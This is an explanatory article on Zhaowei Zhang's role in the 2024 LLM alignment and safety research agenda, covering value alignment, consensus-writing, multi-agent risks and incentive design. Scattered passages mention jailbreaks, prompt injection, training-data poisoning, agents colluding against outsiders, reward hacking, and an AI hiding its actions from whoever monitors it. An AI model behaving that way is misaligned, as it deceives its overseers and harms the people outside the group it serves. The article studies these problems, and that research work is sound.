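# Zhaowei Zhang and the 2024 Research Agenda "Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models"

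## The agenda and what is known of Zhang's part in it

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) is a research agenda by Usman Anwar and David Krueger, both then at the University of Cambridge, and about forty co-authors. It covers large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn to process and produce language from very large amounts of text. It identifies 18 obstacles to making these models safe and poses 214 numbered research questions. Zhaowei Zhang, a doctoral student at Peking University who works on value alignment and game theory, is among the co-authors marked as major contributors.

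The agenda appeared as a preprint on 15 April 2024. A revised version followed on 6 September 2024, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal, published the agenda that month.

Anwar and colleagues wrote the agenda partly to argue that academic researchers can still contribute to alignment and safety. After the unexpected success of LLMs, many academics felt that influential research now required resources that universities do not have. Anwar and colleagues intended each question to be about the size of a dissertation, and they kept the sections modular so that a wide audience could navigate the agenda.

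Two earlier papers, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), had a similar goal but did not focus particularly on LLMs. OpenAI and Anthropic had also published agendas, which Anwar and colleagues criticise for keeping mostly to the research directions each company already favoured. They offer their own varied, largely academic author list as the remedy. Having so many authors also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a given passage.

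### Alignment, safety and assurance

In the agenda, a system is aligned if it is trying to behave as its developer intends, and safe to the degree that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harm. "Unplanned" presumably means unplanned by the developer, since misuse by outsiders is one of the 18 challenges. Assurance is any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned.

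Under these definitions, alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, and safety concerns the consequences. A model that faithfully does what a careless developer intends could therefore be aligned but unsafe. The definition of alignment also takes the developer's intentions as given, an assumption the authors drop when they ask whose values a model should follow.

Anwar and colleagues deliberately leave the definition of alignment ambiguous in one respect. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose 2018 essay *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* they cite on this point, meant the definition *de dicto*, so that an aligned system tries to do "whatever the developer wants", under that description. On the *de re* reading, the system must try to do the particular things that the developer in fact wants. If a model deletes a file because it mistakenly believes that its developer wants the file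 gone, it is aligned on Christiano's reading and misaligned on the *de re* reading. The authors call themselves ambivalent. The choice matters in practice because it determines whether such an error counts as a failure of alignment or of ability, and the authors complain elsewhere that benchmarks, the standard tests for models, cannot distinguish the two.

Much of the agenda is about basic science because its aim is assurance. Engineers can vouch for a bridge or an aircraft because they understand the physics. "Foundational Challenges" argues that LLMs behave like complex systems, with abilities that emerge without anyone designing them, so testing their behaviour may never give enough evidence by itself. Researchers would also need to know how the behaviour arises.

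### The eighteen challenges

The agenda lists seven challenges under scientific understanding, the first of which concerns in-context learning. This is a model's ability to pick up a task from the examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to its parameters, the numbers set during training. Anwar and colleagues compare two explanations. One is that the model stores pattern-matching rules of thumb during training and retrieves whichever fits the prompt. The other, called mesa-optimisation, is that training produces a learning algorithm inside the model, which then runs on whatever the prompt contains.

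Mesa-optimisation has some mathematical support. Bai and colleagues, cited in the agenda, proved in 2023 that a transformer (the architecture behind most LLMs) with 2*L* layers can simulate *L* steps of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, on a two-layer network. But the proof doesn't show that models trained on ordinary text do this, and most experiments so far have used simple tasks such as linear regression. The pattern-matching theories are also incomplete, because they cover learning from worked examples but not, for instance, from interactive feedback.

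This matters for safety because, if some prompt can always make a model behave in any way, safety training cannot rule out jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Petrov and colleagues showed in 2024 that a relatively small transformer can, in principle, approximate any continuous function through its prompt alone, which suggests that such prompts may exist. However, their construction needs hand-crafted weights and unrealistically long prompts, so Anwar and colleagues treat the danger to real models as an open problem. The agenda's website condenses the discussion into seven questions, including which learning algorithms transformers can implement in context and which properties of the training text make this ability emerge.

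The rest of this group goes from single models to groups of them:

- how to define and measure what a model can do
- how abilities change as models grow
- how models reason, and where the limits lie
- what new risks come with LLM-agents, models set up to pursue goals by taking actions
- why the safety of each agent alone does not make several interacting agents safe
- what performance a developer gives up for safety

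The number of questions varies by topic. The website lists eighteen on the effects of scale and six on the risks of single LLM-agents.

Six challenges concern development and deployment, where the methods developers already use fall short. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a model to imitate huge datasets that contain harmful text. Finetuning, the later stage in which developers shape the model's behavior, does not easily undo the damage. Evaluations and the tools for interpreting what happens inside a model are unreliable. The last two challenges are about security. One covers jailbreaks and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads), and the other covers the poisoning of training data.

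The remaining five are sociotechnical, meaning they concern the technology together with the people and institutions around it. They cover the values that developers build into models, malicious use, the trustworthiness of LLM-based systems, economic disruption, and governance. The agenda classifies the other 13 of its 18 challenges as fully technical. The five still account for many of its questions. Governance alone covers questions 181 to 214, which range from the pace of AI progress to the ownership of text that a model writes.

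### What the byline records

Anwar is listed first, followed by fourteen authors marked as major contributors, including Zhang, and then by other contributors and advisers. Krueger is last, the usual position for the senior author in machine-learning papers. Zhang is the only author listed with Peking University. Yaodong Yang, who leads Zhang's research group there, is not a co-author, so the agenda was not a joint project of Zhang's laboratory.

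It is much less clear what "major" meant. It might mean drafting one section, writing parts of several, or months of editing. The revised version has no statement of contributions. The closest thing to one is the acknowledgements, where the authors ("We, in particular UA") thank a number of colleagues for comments on the idea and the early outlines. The initials are evidently Anwar's, which suggests that Anwar led the project from the start, but the passage doesn't connect any author with any section.

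In March 2026, Zhang's personal homepage listed the agenda among selected publications, with the words "As a major contributor" in place of a list of authors. This confirms that the Zhang in the byline is the Peking University student. The listing is weak independent evidence of Zhang's role because it repeats the byline's category and, like the byline, does not link Zhang to a particular section.

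### Zhang's research in outline

Zhang belongs to PAIR-Lab, Yang's group at Peking University's Institute for AI. The Berggruen Institute's profile *Yaodong Yang* describes Yang's field as safe human-AI interaction and value alignment, with work on reinforcement learning (training by reward) and systems of many learning agents. Zhang's publications closely follow the group's interests. The homepage lists authors for seven of its ten selected papers, and Yang is the last author on all seven.

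Zhang was a third-year doctoral candidate in early 2026, so the doctorate seems to have begun in 2023, which would put the agenda in its first year. Zhang already had several papers by then. One, from 2023, proposed a way to evaluate how well LLMs align with differing values. *STAS*, of which Zhang is joint first author, dealt with a standard problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning: how to divide credit among each agent's actions at each moment when the team is rarely rewarded. *ProAgent* used LLMs to build agents that cooperate. A paper from early 2024 was about incentive compatibility, which a set of rules has when each participant does best by reporting truthfully or acting as the designer intends.

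The later papers are on related subjects. *Amulet* (2025) adapts a model to an individual's preferences while the model is in use, and *PoliCon* (2025) tests how well LLMs reach different kinds of political consensus. Zhang's emphasis has shifted more recently. Alignment is still first in the list of research interests on Zhang's homepage, and game theory and mechanism design, the study of how to write rules for self-interested participants, are last. But the interests that Zhang singles out as current are multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, world models, which predict how an environment will change, efficient machine learning and reinforcement learning. Zhang's internships suggest the same shift. Zhang worked at Microsoft Research from September 2025 to January 2026, and in February 2026 started at Kling AI, the video-generation business of the Chinese company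 Kuaishou. The agenda should therefore be compared with Zhang's papers from 2023 and early 2024 rather than with Zhang's current work.

### The works by Zhang that the agenda cites

The byline records Zhang as an author of the agenda as a whole, but does not connect Zhang with any particular part of it. A citation in the agenda shows that someone among the forty-odd authors thought the cited work relevant, whether or not that person wrote it.

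In the reference list, five different first authors named Zhang share the label "Zhang et al., 2023", distinguished only by a letter. Zhaowei Zhang's entry is 2023*d*, *Measuring Value Understanding in Language Models through Discriminator-Critique Gap*, written with Fengshuo Bai, Jun Gao and Yang. The paper is about whether models understand values, and Zhang's homepage lists it under its later title, *ValueDCG*.

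Anwar and colleagues cite this paper in their section on values and also seem to cite it earlier, in their discussion of finetuning. The reference list is ordered by first citation, and the paper's entry falls among the references for finetuning, between papers on shortcut learning (a model's reliance on superficial cues) and papers on rewarding a model's reasoning steps as well as its answers. Because the paper appears to be cited in two quite separate parts of the agenda, the citations do not single out one section as Zhang's, whoever made them.

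The other entry is *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), by Jiaming Ji and colleagues. This was a large PAIR-Lab project, and Zhang is the tenth author in the agenda's entry for it. The survey divides the field into forward and backward alignment. Forward alignment means training systems to be aligned, both by using feedback and by preparing them for conditions that differ from those in training. Backward alignment means gathering evidence about systems once they exist, and governing them. It includes assurance, in a sense close to the agenda's. The survey is mainly a guide to existing methods, while the agenda catalogues what those methods leave unsolved. Anwar and colleagues mention the survey only in one sentence of their closing review of prior work, as a review of alignment techniques for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other systems.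 Almost anyone writing such a review would have included it, so the citation is almost no evidence of Zhang's role.

Shared subject matter is even weaker evidence. Zhang had published on values and on multi-agent systems before April 2024, and the agenda has a challenge on each. But many other researchers work on both subjects, including some of Zhang's co-authors on the agenda, so a shared topic cannot show who drafted a page. The reference list also gives a small reason for caution. The works first cited in the multi-agent challenge range from classic game theory to algorithmic price-fixing, and none of them is by Zhang. *STAS*, *ProAgent* and the paper on incentive compatibility are all absent.

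## Which values a model should follow, and whether it understands them

In the challenge on values (questions 132 to 144), Anwar and colleagues ask which values a model should follow, and whose. Four of Zhang's studies, two from 2023 and two from 2025, bear on these questions.

### Justifying a choice of values

Developers usually start from Askell and colleagues' 2021 proposal that a model should be helpful, harmless and honest. These values are hard to object to, but they mean different things to different people. Anwar and colleagues also found very little work arguing for these values over others, such as human rights, cooperativeness or corrigibility (openness to correction).

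Consulting the public does not remove the difficulty. In OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI project, one team had a chatbot press people on the reasons for their choices, to find values that hold across political ideologies. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) objects that Republicans and Democrats may well agree that the wisdom of elders is important, but it is unclear how this would guide a model's everyday tasks.

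It is also unclear what counts as evidence of someone's values. Developers mostly rely on revealed preferences, meaning which of several answers people pick. Anwar and colleagues suspect that this is largely for algorithmic convenience, and their question 135 is whether principles or stated preferences should take precedence. People's choices can conflict with their principles or stated preferences. For example, someone may sincerely want a model to point out their mistakes but still pick the answer that flatters them.

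Question 133 asks how the right values depend on the type of system and its use. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had already argued in *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* that one set of values will not suit every job. They say doctors should put patients first while lawyers should favour their clients, so models should be able to follow different value systems while staying helpful, honest and harmless.

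To test whether models can do this, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a measure from social psychology. The model chooses from six menus, each with nine ways to divide coins between itself and a fictional stranger. If it keeps *A*ₛ coins on average and gives away *A*ₒ, its score is the angle arctan((*A*ₒ − 50)/(*A*ₛ − 50)). The ideal angle is 0° for an individualist and 45° for a "prosocial" participant, who maximises the total for both. They told each model to pretend to be altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive, and measured how far its angle was from the target for that value.

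They ran the test ten times on each of eight models from early 2023, including GPT-4, Claude and several small models based on Meta's LLaMA. GPT-4 came closest to the targets overall, and Claude was second. Nearly all the models did well when they had to be prosocial and worse when they had to be competitive or altruistic. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training steers models away from values that sound harmful. That cannot explain the weak results on altruism, and there they suggest that an even split takes less planning.

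The altruism target is also odd. Zhang and colleagues set it at 57.15°, the boundary of the altruistic category, because most models could not reach the ideal. But a participant who always gives the stranger as many coins as the menus allow ends up at about 61°, so they score about four points worse than one at the boundary.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since developers have long since replaced all eight models. Even at the time, a good score showed only that a model could keep up a role through six small choices about imaginary coins. It was not evidence about whether a medical model should be altruistic, the subject of question 132.

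### Conflicts between values, and between people

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when the most useful answer carries some risk. If someone asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous, the answer helps a parent deciding where to keep the bottle, but it could also help someone planning an overdose. A model that ranks harmlessness first would not answer the parent. Anwar and colleagues list other options, such as making the principles more specific or borrowing from social choice theory, but leave open which is best. Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision.

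In their 2023 coin experiments, Zhang and colleagues noticed more unsafe behaviour from Claude than from OpenAI's models, and took this as partial evidence of a trade-off between the two values. However, GPT-4 followed its assigned values better than Claude and, on their account, also behaved more safely, which a simple trade-off would not predict.

If developers settle such conflicts badly, or without noticing them, they can cause value imposition, in which a small group's values spread to a whole society through its models. Anwar and colleagues cite a finding that LLMs answer psychological tests most like people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Training may contribute to this. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that models reflect the values of different countries better before finetuning than after, possibly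 because finetuning selects one perspective from data that contains many. This evidence is also relevant to question 143, about how values pass from one stage of development to the next.

One response is to let each user decide. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, adapt a model to a user's stated preference while it is writing, without changing its parameters. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by giving every possible next token a probability. For each token, Amulet does the following:

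1. It runs the model twice, once with the user's question and preference (such as "be concise") and once with the question alone. Call the resulting probabilities π₁ and π_base.
2. It gives each token *a* a utility, *u*ₜ(*a*) = α(log πₜ(*a*) − log π_base(*a*)), which is positive if the preference has made that token more likely.
3. It shifts probability towards the tokens with high utility, with one penalty for straying from π₁ and another for moving too far in a single round.
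4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities, for a fixed number of rounds.
5. It draws a token from the final probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

Zhang and colleagues derive an exact formula for step 3, which keeps the extra computation small:

πₜ₊₁(*a*) ∝ exp[(η Σᵢ *u*ᵢ(*a*) + ληt log π₁(*a*) + log πₜ(*a*)) / (tλη + 1)]

The sum runs over all rounds so far, λ sets the penalty for moving away from π₁, and η is the step size. With the paper's settings (α = λ = 2 and η = 10), if the preference doubled a token's probability, the first round multiplies that token's weight by a further factor of about 1.9, and later rounds amplify the difference again.

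The main experiments covered four models with seven or eight billion parameters, four sets of questions and four preferences (creative, verbose, concise and uplifting). Amulet had the best score in 75% of the 64 combinations, and Linear Alignment, the next best method, had the best score in 20%. The gains varied widely. With Llama 3.1, the score for creativity on one set of questions rose from 0.35 to 0.62, while Qwen2's average score for verbosity fell from 0.31 to 0.30. The researchers wrote the preferences themselves, and the scores came from a reward model, which is a model trained to rate answers, with GPT-4o as a second judge. The results therefore show that other models rate Amulet's text as more creative or concise, which is weaker than showing that it satisfies users.

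These preferences are also mostly about style. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) criticises personalisation that mirrors a user's style without grounding in the stable values that shape how the person reasons across situations. Amulet could in principle take a prompt about values, but these experiments do not show how well that would work. It is better suited to question 139, on changes in values over time, because a user whose preferences change can write a new prompt.

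Serving each user's preferences settles conflicts between users only when they don't need to share an answer. For example, one person can have a concise reply and another a long one. But Amulet's utility depends only on the current user's prompt, so it gives no weight to anyone else the reply might affect. Any protection for third parties has to come from the original model. Amulet may not serve the user well either. One of the eight preferences in the full experiments was "sycophantic", a request that conflicts with honesty. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that pluralism can fail within a single conversation if the model just agrees with whoever is talking to it.

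### Finding a consensus

Some decisions apply to everyone, so people who disagree have to accept the same result. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PoliCon*, tested whether LLMs can write resolutions that satisfy several political parties. They collected 2,225 issues from European Parliament records from 2009 to 2022. For each issue, the model reads the background and the positions of two, four or six parties and drafts a resolution. GPT-4o-mini predicts each party's support, *u*ᵢ, on a scale from 0 to 9. Where seats matter, the researchers assign each party a random share of them, *w*ᵢ.

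What counts as success depends on the objective:

- simple majority: Σ*w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ is at least 5
- two-thirds majority: Σ*w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ is at least 6.67
- veto: a simple majority, plus a score of at least 6 from a party with veto power
- Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls: the lowest *u*ᵢ should be as high as possible
- utilitarian: the sum of all the *u*ᵢ should be as high as possible

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the six models by most measures, won a simple majority in 88–90% of cases but a two-thirds majority in 53–58%. On the Rawlsian objective with six parties, the least satisfied party gave Gemini's drafts an average of 3.5 out of 9. On the utilitarian objective, average support across the six parties was 6.7.

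With two parties, the very crude strategy of copying the larger party's position won a majority 80% of the time, more often than three of the six models did. Zhang and colleagues also found that successful drafts usually relied on the largest party's support rather than on an alliance of smaller ones. A model can therefore do well under majority rule by giving the largest party what it wants, which is close to the value imposition that question 138 is meant to prevent.

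The simulated votes are a reasonable but imprecise guide. Predictions for each party differed from real votes by 1.36 points on average. Only 1.67 points separate a simple majority from a two-thirds majority, although some of the errors should cancel out across parties. On 100 resolutions written by LLMs, the predictions differed from human ratings by 1.61 points on average.

Zhang and colleagues also report partisan bias, because support across parties resembled real voting even though they had reassigned the seats at random. The pattern disappeared in a control that used one party's position as the resolution. Bias in the models is one explanation. Another, which this control would not rule out, is that any compromise text will please parties near the centre more than those at the edges.

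PoliCon is most relevant to question 137, on methods for balancing conflicting values. It helps less with question 138, on fair ways to choose a model's values, because the researchers choose the parties, seats and objective before the model writes anything. A draft can win a large majority and still serve the worst-off party badly, so someone has to justify the voting rule, just as they would have to justify choosing helpfulness or honesty.

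A group does not always need a single text. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) uses an LLM to produce several statements that represent distinct opinions. According to *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale*, one of the teams in OpenAI's project worried that too much emphasis on consensus would conceal the variety of views. Zhang has since written a tutorial that covers both approaches and discusses bias and the cost of interaction as remaining challenges.

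### What is easy to measure

Developers may also give models certain values because those are the ones they know how to encode. Anwar and colleagues call this a technical lottery, by analogy with Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery", in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware. Their example is honesty, which developers tend to neglect in favour of helpfulness and harmlessness because honesty costs more to evaluate. They suspect that commercial lotteries also matter, since methods that bring quick profits let a company hire more people and buy more computing power.

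Zhang's studies also depend on measurable proxies, using coins for concern for others and predicted votes for a party's interests. Question 140 is whether such proxies can be robust, and *Amulet* provides some direct evidence. Its scores generally improved over the first 40 to 80 rounds, then fell if the process went on too long. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the procedure was overfitting its utility, which only approximates what the user wants.

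### Understanding or mimicry

Most tests of a model's values infer them from its answers to moral or political questions. Anwar and colleagues warn that these answers can change with the wording of the prompt and recommend tests based on realistic uses such as recruitment. A more basic problem, raised in Question 142, is how to tell whether a model understands a value or only mimics it. An LLM can adopt many personas, so it may not reliably hold any values.

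In a sample conversation from the 2023 coin test, a model playing an altruist chooses among options that all let it keep 85 coins and give a stranger between 15 and 85. It picks the option that gives the stranger 50, then explains that it has generously given away 85 coins and kept only 50. The explanation sounds altruistic, but it reverses the two amounts, and the model could have given the stranger 35 more coins without keeping fewer itself.

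Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *ValueDCG*, tried to measure this kind of mismatch. DCG stands for "discriminator-critique gap", the difference between recognising something and explaining it. In the recognition test, the model reads a short text and decides whether it expresses a given value. Its score, *Q*_dis, is the percentage of answers that match human labels. In the explanation test, the model receives the correct label and must explain why it fits, change the text to express the opposite value, and rebut a different interpretation. GPT-4o rates each response from 1 to 5, and the average, put on the same scale as *Q*_dis, is *Q*_cri. For each value, ValueDCG is |*Q*_dis − *Q*_cri|, and a smaller gap is supposed to indicate better understanding.

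The current version of the paper reports these averages over 13 values, with up to 500 texts for each:

| Model | Recognition | Explanation | ValueDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.3 | 67.2 | 23.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.0 | 69.8 | 24.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51.5 | 71.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.3 | 66.9 | 19.5 |

Although the paper dates from 2023, these figures must be later, because both Llama 3 and GPT-4o came out after the agenda's first version.

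Zhang and colleagues' averages do not support their conclusion that explanation improves faster than recognition as models grow, and that understanding therefore declines. Between the smallest and largest Llama 2 models, recognition rose by 6.2 points and explanation by 4.6. The average gap between the two grew because the largest model's recognition varied so much between values, with 94.4% for conformity and 14.3% for security. Random guessing among the three labels would score about 33%, so the security score suggests that the model systematically disagreed with the labels or misread the question format.

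Some of the labels are debatable. In one sample, somebody tells their mother not to use cannabis while looking after a young child. The label is "power", which the paper defines as status or control over people and resources. The model's explanation is about responsible parenting and does not mention power.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a small gap between a model's recognition and explanation scores can mean that it is bad at both tasks. They also warn against comparing the two scores, since they have different distributions, but ValueDCG is calculated by subtracting one from the other. High scores on both would be better evidence of understanding than a small gap. Even then, the model sees the right label before it explains anything, so a good explanation may only show that it can argue for a conclusion it has been given.

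*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that profiles from questionnaires designed for people do not reliably describe how models behave in realistic conversations. Wording also still affects models' answers. When *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) asked a version of Google's Gemma 3 political questions, each worded five ways, at least four of the five answers agreed in only 73% of 2,000 cases.

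Two other 2026 studies, by different researchers named Zhang, help to separate consistency from understanding. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared ten models' answers to an abstract questionnaire with their responses to concrete dilemmas. All ten models gave benevolence and tradition higher priority in the dilemmas, and nine gave conformity lower priority. The models also changed their priorities to suit a role. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, support for the value was highest when the model had to argue for it, lower with no role and lowest when it had to argue against it. If current models follow roles this easily, a high score on a test like the 2023 coin test is mostly evidence that they follow instructions.

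Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey. The models' answers varied from one query to the next, but they clustered around a narrow set of values. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. In a separate emoji-prediction test, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often repeated the same wrong answer. These results seem like decent evidence that models have stable tendencies, which is some progress on question 141. They do not show that models understand the values, since a model can be consistently wrong.

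### Doubts about "value alignment"

Anwar and colleagues end by asking whether value alignment is the right way to frame the problem. Philosophers still disagree about what values are and whether any are universal, and it is hard to turn an abstract value into a rule for a particular case. The framing may also imply that a technical solution exists for a problem that partly needs a political one. Their most practical objection is that the framing treats a model in isolation. Some people could still use a model with good values to exercise power over others.

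Zhang's papers answer part of this. The 2023 paper on heterogeneous values rejects a single value system for every model. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly argues that the task is to navigate between the partly conflicting values of many parties. But the 2023 paper still measures success as a model's distance from a target value, and someone has to choose the target. Zhang and colleagues go further in *PoliCon*, where they make power part of the test and warn that using AI in government could reinforce existing biases and encourage over-reliance on automated decisions. They do not examine who should control the model that writes the resolutions.

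In a blog post that comes closest to a direct reply, Zhang tries to clarify what "sociotechnical" means for alignment and proposes a "computable, multi-scale view" of the problem. This would add institutions to the problem while keeping it formal. Anwar and colleagues also see a role for numbers in sociotechnical research, but as part of a broader qualitative analysis to which the affected communities contribute. On that view, a computable account could help compare ways of choosing a model's values but could not determine who gets to choose them.

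## Incentives and the safety of many agents together

Anwar and colleagues criticize "value alignment" for treating a model in isolation, and the same criticism applies to safety testing. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (questions 54 to 62) argues that a group of LLM-agents can be unsafe even if each one is safe by itself. This is because, as game theory shows, agents that each choose well for themselves can produce a result that is worse for all of them.

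Suppose a hundred agents share a slow server, and each sends its request again whenever it has to wait. This is sensible for any one agent, since the second request might get through sooner. But when they all do it, the server has twice as much work and they all wait longer, a problem that testing one agent alone wouldn't reveal.

### How groups of agents can fail

Experience with other agents will probably make up only a small part of LLMs' training, so their behaviour in groups depends heavily on dispositions they picked up from text, which could include altruism or spite. Question 54 is how training and prompting shape this behaviour. Question 55 is how to measure cooperation, perhaps by adapting tests for reinforcement-learning agents, such as Melting Pot.

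Because pretraining is so expensive, many agents also run on the same few models and can all fail in the same way (question 57). If three reviewing agents each miss one error in ten, all three will miss a given error one time in a thousand if their mistakes are independent, but one time in ten if they share the same blind spots. Anwar and colleagues suggest making agents more diverse, but doubt that giving each a different personality in its prompt would be enough. Similarity may have benefits too, and question 56 is how to use it to help agents cooperate.

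Groups may also develop abilities that no member has alone (question 58). In earlier experiments, groups of learning agents developed bartering and tool use this way. Such abilities are hard to predict, so developers may not know what to test for.

Even successful cooperation can be harmful, because agents may collude at the expense of people outside the group. Simple pricing algorithms have done this in real markets. Questions 59 to 61 are about testing for collusion, preventing it and training agents to avoid it.

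Economists and researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning have remedies for some of these problems, including contracts, side payments and reputation systems. Question 62 is how to adapt these remedies to LLM-agents. Anwar and colleagues doubt that this will be easy, because LLM-agents have no explicit objectives, share many human biases and are too large for the usual training methods.

### Races between developers

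The companies that build these agents face a similar problem. Most might prefer to be careful, but a company that expects its rivals to cut corners has a reason to do the same. Question 185 is how to discourage irresponsible development, and question 186 is how to better understand races between companies, for instance through game theory or historical comparisons.

A game-theoretic model can show why developers might rush and how often regulators would have to catch them for a fine to work. In an invented example, two developers each gain 3 if both are careful and 2 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. Each gains 1 more by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and end up with 2 instead of 3. A fine of 1.5 could reverse this only if regulators catch more than two-thirds of offenders, since the expected fine has to be greater than 1.

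This is one reason to combine regulation with outside audits of how companies work, as the agenda proposes. Anwar and colleagues warn that an early 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues makes simplifying assumptions that may not hold in real races.

### Changing the rules around the agents

On 20 February 2024, two months before the agenda appeared, Zhang, Bai and four colleagues posted *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, a paper on how better rules could align self-interested agents with human aims. They argue that alignment researchers mostly work on technical components such as data and training algorithms, while research on the social side mostly covers governance and evaluation. They want methods that handle both at once, so that a system trained in one context still serves people in another. They call this the Incentive Compatibility Sociotechnical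 Alignment Problem.

They propose changing the rules rather than an agent's learned goals, so that the agent serves people by pursuing those goals. In their cake-cutting example, two agents each want as much cake as possible, and their user wants an equal split. If the agent that cuts the cake has to choose second, its best option is to cut it in half.

The paper contains proposals rather than experiments. Its June 2025 revision is titled *Roadmap on Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment and Governance in Sociotechnical Systems*, and Zhang's homepage lists the paper as a talk at the AGI 2025 conference.

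#### Mechanism design

Mechanism design means writing rules for self-interested participants, and it is useful when the designer does not know what each of them wants. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them.

In an even simpler case, three users share a setting that runs from 0 to 20. They want it at 2, 5 and 8, and each prefers values closer to their own target. If the system takes the mean of their reports, honest reports give 5. But the third user can get 8 by reporting 17, since (2 + 5 + 17)/3 = 8. The others can misreport too, and if each user keeps adjusting to the others, they end up reporting 0, 0 and 20. The setting is then about 6.7, and the system can learn very little from the reports about what anyone wants.

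If the system takes the median instead, the result is again 5, and it stays 5 even if the third user reports 17. The third user can move the median only by reporting less than 5, which makes the result worse for them. The first user can move it only by reporting more than 5, which is also worse for them, and the second already has their preferred setting. Each user therefore does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report.

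This depends on the assumption about preferences. If the third user wanted 8 but would rather have 2 than 5, they could get 2 by reporting 2. It also depends on who can take part. If the third user could enter two extra agents that also asked for 8, the median would become 8. This could be a serious weakness with AI agents, which are easy to copy.

For harder cases, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a neural network could search for suitable rules by minimising

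loss = −*F*(*g*, *c*) + α Σₖ rgtₖ

Here *g* is the rule that decides the outcome, *c* sets any payments, and *F* measures how well the outcome serves a chosen social value, such as fairness. The regret, rgtₖ, is how much agent *k* could gain by misreporting its goals, and α sets how heavily regret is penalized. The resulting rules are only approximately incentive-compatible, because the search can select a rule with some regret if its *F* is high enough. As with the voting rules in *PoliCon*, someone still has to choose *F*.

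The participants can be people as well as AI agents. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, applies the same idea to the people who rate models' answers, since careless or dishonest ratings can undermine training.

#### Contract theory

Contract theory is the study of how one party can design terms that lead another to act in the first party's interest, even when the first cannot see everything the other knows or does. Zhang and colleagues favour "self-enforcing" contracts because they think that monitoring an AI's compliance from outside would be impractical. At each step, the AI receives an incentive *g*ₜ that depends on how much its action benefits people. The incentives build up into a reputation,

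*r*ₜ = λ*r*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)*g*ₜ

and the AI chooses the action that maximises its own utility plus its reputation, *u*ₜ + *r*ₜ.

Suppose λ is 0.9, and cutting a corner earns no incentive but is worth 1 more to the AI than doing the job properly. Doing the job properly adds only a tenth of the incentive to the AI's current reputation, so the incentive has to be more than 10 to outweigh the gain from cutting the corner. If the AI also gave full weight to its future reputation, any incentive over 1 would be enough.

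Even with the contract, someone still has to monitor the AI. Setting the incentive requires knowing how much the action really benefited people, and an AI that can hide its actions may be able to hide that too.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) applies contract theory to the reward that developers use in training. It builds on a 2019 paper by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who interpreted this reward as an incomplete contract. This interpretation would explain reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its developers wanted. The 2026 paper formulates the idea as an optimisation problem in which the LLM is the party that responds to the contract.

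#### Bayesian persuasion

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) explains that in Bayesian persuasion, a sender influences a receiver's actions by controlling what the receiver learns. In the classical version, the sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal. The receiver knows this rule, updates its beliefs using Bayes' theorem, and does what is best for itself. Zhang and colleagues make the human the sender and the AI the receiver.

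For example, suppose an AI is deleting files and knows that 30% of them are important. It asks for approval only if it thinks a file is at least 50% likely to be important. If the human flags only the important files, the AI asks about 30% of the files. If the human also flags three-sevenths of the others, 60% of the files are flagged, and half of those are important. The AI then asks about every flagged file, twice as many as before, even though it knows how the human chooses what to flag. This stops working if the AI can check the files itself, so the method is least useful with an AI that knows more than its user.

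*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), on which Zhang is the third of nine authors, has LLMs do the persuading. The persuader tells the listener how honest to assume it is, rather than committing to a rule in advance. For instance, a car seller might say that they lie about bad cars 80% of the time.

In 100 test scenarios, He and colleagues counted how often the listener, usually another LLM, accepted the offer. When DeepSeek-V3.1 knew the relevant probabilities and the listener's interests, it succeeded 98% of the time with explicit calculations and 83% with the same reasoning in everyday language. A simple approach succeeded 58% of the time, and a more rhetorical one 56%. When the models had to work out the probabilities and interests for themselves, the everyday version succeeded 96% of the time and the simple approach 84%. In the first setting, the smallest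 model, Qwen3-0.6B, succeeded 51% of the time with explicit calculations and 55% with the simple approach.

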